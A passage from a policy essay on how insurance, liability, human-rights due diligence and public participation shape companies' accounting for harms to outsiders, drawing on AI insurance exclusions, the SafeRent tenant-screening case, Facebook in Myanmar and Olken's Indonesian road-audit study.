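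Insurers have so far been at least as interested in avoiding AI risks as in pricing them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that more of them are asking American state regulators to let them use three standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which may lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

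An insurance exclusion gives a wealthy company more reason to prevent the harm, because the company would have to pay for it itself. But a small company's victims may get nothing, and no insurer will be inspecting its safeguards.

John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad exclusions and says there has been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money when companies buy cover. With few claims, insurers have little data for setting premiums. The lack of claims may also mean that insured companies have had to pay for little of the harm in the incident databases, though lawsuits take years. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI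 risks.

Liability has changed what AI companies do in individual cases. Applicants had to sue SafeRent before it agreed to have an independent party validate any new score for voucher holders. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies in general take more care where they face more liability. Liability also does nothing for people who never find out they were harmed, and it discourages frank assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting good-faith research and audits that follow accepted practice, without excusing the harm. This would encourage candour if courts could protect the assessment while still holding the company liable for the harm.

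### Ranking harms by what they do to people

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are a direct attempt to stop companies scoring harms to outsiders too low. Under the Principles, companies should look for the harm they may do to people's rights and, if they can't deal with everything at once, start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right, not on what it costs the company. Companies may include this work in their ordinary risk management, provided it covers risks to people and not just to the company.

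In the tenant-screening example, these tests again rank the harm to wrongly flagged applicants above the harm to landlords who get bad tenants, partly because nobody can give back a flat that has gone to someone else. The Principles are less helpful with small harms to many people, as they have no formula for comparing a slight loss of trust among ten million voters with the loss of 1,000 homes. The EU's reporting standards use the same three tests for the impact half of double materiality and have the same limitation.

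The Principles are voluntary, and many companies don't appear to follow them. In 2020 the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark examined what 229 large companies in high-risk industries had published. Almost half got no points for the part of the Principles about finding and dealing with harm. Some of these companies may have done the work without publishing it, and points for publishing a procedure don't show that the procedure made anyone safer.

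Facebook commissioned such an assessment of its role in Myanmar from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. The assessment was frank about harm to outsiders, including members of the Rohingya minority who had never used Facebook, but it came more than a year after the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country.

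### Letting the people affected judge

An assessor who has never been refused a flat may not know how much harm a refusal does. The people affected can point out harms that nobody had thought of. They can also correct a score that is too low if the organisation lets them set it, as Māori teams did in five New Zealand environmental statements. To prevent the organisation from disregarding a harm, they need a say in the decision itself.

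Good experimental evidence on participation comes from a different field. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied corruption in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. In some villages he told officials that government auditors would definitely inspect the project, when the usual chance was about 4%, and the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. In others he encouraged villagers to attend the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. More villagers came and spoke, but on average this made little difference to how much went missing.

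Olken's result suggests that inviting the public to a meeting is a poor substitute for an audit. The villagers could ask questions but had little power to punish anyone, and laypeople struggle to spot hidden overspending on gravel. Participation may work better for judging how badly a harm affects people, because those who suffer it know this best.

Participation also takes up participants' time. Suppose the tenant-screening company asks 12 voucher holders to attend three five-hour sessions. Paying them $40 an hour would cost $7,200, which is little compared with the $300,000 check. If the company doesn't pay them, each gives up 15 hours and may have to arrange childcare. If 20 companies ask the same 12 people because a local housing charity recommends them, each person gives up 300 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks. Those who keep volunteering will tend to be people with time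 to spare, and they may not be the ones who lose most from a wrongful flag.

New York's hiring law puts an even greater burden on the people it is meant to protect, because it relies partly on applicants reading a bias audit and deciding whether to apply. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and extracting their data. Employers had posted them in different formats and on different parts of their websites. An applicant who finds an audit and dislikes the result can ask to be assessed another way, but the employer usually doesn't have to agree, and the applicant's only other option is to give up on the job.

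A panel of current voucher holders can't speak for people who will need a flat in ten years, and its members may give little weight to a benefit that goes to someone else, such as a landlord who becomes willing to let an empty flat. A company can also cite the panel's involvement as approval of a decision the panel couldn't stop. The SafeRent plaintiffs did get some power, but only after more than two years in court.
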